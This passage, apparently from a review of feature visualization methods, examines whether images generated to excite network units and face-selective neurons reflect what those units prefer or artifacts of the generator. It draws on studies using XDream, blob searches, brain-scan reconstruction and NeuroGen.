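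They visualized these units in two ways. One was XDream, with a generator trained on ImageNet and 100 rounds of 50 images. The other used only bright and dark blobs:

1. Make 2,500 images, each from a soft blob at a random position.
2. Multiply each image by the unit's response to it and add up the results.
3. Add the sum to a fresh set of 2,500 blob images and return to step 2, for 100 rounds in all.

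It is easiest to see what this does for a unit that simply computes a weighted sum of pixels, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. If the blobs $g_i$ average to zero, the first round gives

$$\sum_i (w \cdot g_i)\, g_i \;\approx\; N C w,$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $C$ describes how brightness at neighbouring pixels varies together in the blobs. The result is a blurred copy of the weights $w$. Nothing in it comes from photographs, but it also can't show anything much finer than a blob.

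Both methods gave images with a face-like layout for the face-selective units and something like a flower for the flower-selective units. The generator therefore didn't put faces into every image, and the layout of the faces it produced must have come largely from the units. The blob images can't show whether the skin, fur and other fine detail in XDream's images came from the units or the generator, because blobs can't represent such detail.

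XDream's images activated the units far more than photographs of faces did, with an effect size of 0.76, compared with 0.16 for the blob images, which were made without a learned generator. The blob images therefore gave clearer evidence about where the layout came from, but they were probably further from what the units respond to most.

Baek and colleagues' measure of how face-like the images are is less convincing than the images themselves. They correlated each image, pixel by pixel, with the same 200 photographs of faces that they had used to select the units. For the simple unit above, selection requires

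$$w \cdot (\bar x_{\text{face}} - \bar x_{\text{other}}) > 0,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average picture in each group. The weights must then resemble the average face to some degree, and so must a blurred copy of them. Real units in the fifth layer aren't this simple, but some resemblance would follow from the selection alone. A better sign that the preference is real is that the units also responded more strongly to several sets of new faces than to other objects.

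These units also differed from the macaque neurons that respond to individual features. Scrambled faces activated them no more than non-face objects did, so their response seems to depend on the arrangement of the whole face. Testing them with an isolated eye or mouth would have given the false impression that the feature played no part in their preference.

Baek and colleagues then trained AlexNet on different sets of photographs and repeated the blob search. The face-like layout was clear after training on ImageNet with an added class of faces, and it broke down after training on 500 ImageNet classes without recognizable faces. Since this search used no generator, the change must have come from the units.

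### Starting from a known answer

The surest way to test a generator is to use it on a unit whose preference the researcher already knows. The networks trained on scrambled photographs and the artificial units with a central area and a surrounding ring were both tests of this kind, but neither shows whether DeePSim adds things that usually appear alongside an object. To test this for the lawn mower, one could cut mowers out of their photographs, paste them onto random backgrounds and train a classifier on the results. Grass would not help this classifier recognize mowers, so its lawn mower unit should not respond to grass, which a few test pictures could confirm. If DeePSim still put grass under the mower when visualizing that unit, the grass would come from the generator.

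Research that reconstructs the pictures people have seen from their brain scans offers a test of this kind on a larger scale, because the original picture is known. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two methods that had produced strikingly realistic results on the Natural Scenes Dataset. Both methods predict features of the picture from the scan, including features that represent a text description of it, and give them to a diffusion model. On a second dataset, whose test pictures differ more from the training pictures, the results stayed realistic but were much less accurate. Even when people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the diffusion models produced realistic scenes that bore little resemblance to the shapes.

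Shirakawa and colleagues tested how much the scans contributed to one of the methods by shuffling each voxel's values across the test pictures, which should remove all information about which picture the person saw. They then followed the original study's procedure, generating five images per picture and keeping the one most similar to the actual picture, and some of the results looked convincing.

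This is less mysterious than it sounds. Shirakawa and colleagues found that the pictures in the dataset fall into about 40 groups, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis. If a random image had a 1 in 40 chance of showing the right subject, the chance that at least one of five did would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{39}{40}\right)^5 \approx 12\%.$$

That would leave plenty of good examples to show, even though the scans had contributed nothing. A researcher who searches for a unit's preferred image several times and publishes the result that looks most like an object runs a similar risk.

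Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the generators without the brain scans, by giving each method the true features of the target picture. The diffusion methods produced images that had the right subject but didn't look much like the target. An older method, which adjusts an image until its features in a classifier match the required ones, came much closer. So the diffusion methods would have changed the picture even if the scans had been read perfectly. This check is similar to a reconstruction test, except that it uses the code the method computes from the picture instead of searching for a better one.

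The step from scan to features has a limit of its own. Both methods use linear regression, which predicts the features of a new picture as

$$\hat y = \sum_i m_i\, y_i,$$

where the $y_i$ are the features of the training pictures. The scan determines only the weights $m_i$. However unusual the picture a person sees, the prediction is a mixture of features from training, and the diffusion model turns the mixture into a realistic scene. When Shirakawa and colleagues left out one group of pictures at a time, such as skiing, the predicted features often failed to identify that group in every single case.

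A common measure of success barely reflected this failure. It counts how often the predicted features are closer to those of the right picture than to those of another test picture, and this was still often more than half the time. Wang and Ponce's comparison of image pairs from the same site with pairs from different sites works in the same way. Either test can give a result somewhat above chance even when most of the picture is wrong.

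These reconstruction methods don't search for what a unit prefers, so their errors don't carry over directly to feature visualization. But a diffusion model can still turn poor or even meaningless input into a realistic picture, which is another reason not to score visualizations by their realism.

### Face neurons whose images don't look like faces

If realism came from the unit, neurons that respond to faces should produce realistic faces whenever the generator can draw them. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, using XDream and macaque neurons. They collected 39 images from neurons that strongly preferred faces to objects and 47 from neurons that didn't, and asked people online what they saw. As a control, they had the generator redraw photographs of faces as closely as it could.

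| Images | Answered "yes" to "Is there a face in this image?" | Average rating from 1 (not a face) to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| The same kind of photographs, redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Images for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The synthetic images for face neurons activated them about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron responded more strongly to its synthetic images, firing 64 spikes per second above its background rate, compared with 26 for human faces and 18 for monkey faces. But when people described that neuron's image in one word, only 19% wrote "face" and 16% wrote "monkey".

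The redrawn photographs show that DeePSim can draw a face that most people recognize, so an inability to draw faces doesn't explain why the search failed to produce one. The neurons therefore don't need a recognizable face to fire strongly. They may still respond to features that faces contain, since people found a face in these images somewhat more often than in those for other neurons. However, the neurons belonged to monkeys, which might see a face where the human judges didn't.

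Bardon and colleagues would have reached a different conclusion if they had used only photographs. Across the photographs, the face neurons generally fired more for pictures that people found more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. Most photographs that contain the features driving these neurons also contain a whole face, just as most photographs of mowers also contain grass. A generator that draws only realistic objects would also keep the features and the face together, so its images would make the neurons appear to respond to faces as such.

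### BigGAN images for human brain areas

NeuroGen searches BigGAN's codes for images that a model fitted to brain scans predicts will activate a chosen area of the human brain. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) tested its images on six new people. They targeted one area that responds most to faces, one to bodies and one to written words. For each area, they showed 40 synthetic images with the highest predicted responses, 40 with average predicted responses, and two matching sets of photographs.

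In all three areas, the images with high predictions produced stronger responses than the average ones. In the face and body areas, the best synthetic images did about as well as the best photographs. In the word area, they did worse. This may be because most of them show things that usually carry text, such as bottles, watches and a speedometer, but the text is unreadable, while the photographs include legible road signs. Gu and colleagues point out that BigGAN never learned to draw text by itself.

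This looks like an extreme form of the lawn mower problem, since BigGAN drew the accompanying objects but left out most of what the area prefers. Someone who saw only the synthetic images might conclude that the area responds to bottles and dials. This explanation isn't certain, because the photographs differ from the synthetic images in other ways, but comparing responses to otherwise identical bottles with and without readable text would be an easy test.

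The faces were recognizably human but not entirely lifelike. They still activated one face area, at the front of the temporal lobe, more strongly than the best photographs did, and a second set of scans showed the same result. Gu and colleagues suggest that the odd faces may have seemed new and attracted more attention. If so, the extra response came more from the generator's mistakes than from a better match to what the area prefers. Gu and colleagues had set BigGAN to favour realistic images over varied ones, so a search with settings that allowed more variety might have found different faces.

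ImageNet's classes could also have shaped the pictures. As Baek and colleagues note, the dataset contains faces but has no class for them, while it has many classes for dog breeds. BigGAN can therefore draw a human face only in classes whose photographs include people, but it can easily draw a dog's face. The faces it drew were recognizably human, so dogs probably didn't replace people altogether. A generator trained with a class for faces might still have drawn more of them, or better ones. Even a dog among the images would be weak evidence that the generator had substituted it for a person, because a face area may respond to dogs' faces too.

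Bardon and colleagues' results are weak evidence that generators trained on ImageNet tend to produce dog-like images. In one task, people chose the best label for an image from five categories, so guessing would give each label 20%. For images made for neurons with no preference for faces, they chose "dog" 31% of the time when it was available and "face" 27%. The generator may have added dog-like features unrelated to what these neurons respond to, but people also readily see animals in vague textures, and some of the neurons may have responded to animal features. Showing the same people images from searches with shuffled scores would help to separate these explanations. If they saw just as many dogs in those images, the neurons would be very unlikely to be the cause.
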